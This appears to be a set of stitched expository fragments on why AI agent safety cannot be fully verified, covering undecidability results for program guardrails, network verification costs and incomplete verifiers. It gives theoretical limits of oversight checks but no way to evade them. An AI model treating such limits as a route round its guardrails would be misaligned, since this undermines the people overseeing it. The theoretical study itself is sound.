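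*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) draws a similar conclusion about guardrails that decide which programs an AI agent may run. No algorithm can block every member of a non-trivial set of dangerous programs and nothing else. A guardrail can block all of them if it also blocks some harmless ones.

These theorems also show that Omohundro went too far when he claimed, in one of his replies, that any system that is actually safe has a formal proof of its safety. He based this on a different theorem of Gödel's, the completeness theorem, which guarantees a proof only for statements that are true in every model of the axioms. A program can be safe even if the statement that it is safe isn't true in every model. His main argument doesn't depend on the claim, because an engineer who designs a system for verification can avoid programs like the Goldbach one.

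An ordinary ReLU network has no loops that could run forever, and a complete solver that uses exact arithmetic will eventually settle any failure query written in linear arithmetic. The obstacle is the time this takes, and Pérez-Acle finds a similar obstacle for programs with a time limit $T$. A machine can compute the answer to any question about these programs, but a checker that is always right must spend almost all of $T$ on some of them.

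Pérez-Acle also proves that a gatekeeper can keep a checkable list that includes every program it must admit and none it must refuse, if it may leave out other safe programs. A sound but incomplete verifier has the same limitation, since it certifies some safe classifiers and returns "unknown" for others. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, the theoretical obstruction depended on deliberately constructed programs and was not typical.

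If a network becomes part of an agent that runs indefinitely and can store unlimited information, a certificate for each single decision would still hold. But no method can determine, for every such agent, whether it will ever reach a forbidden state.
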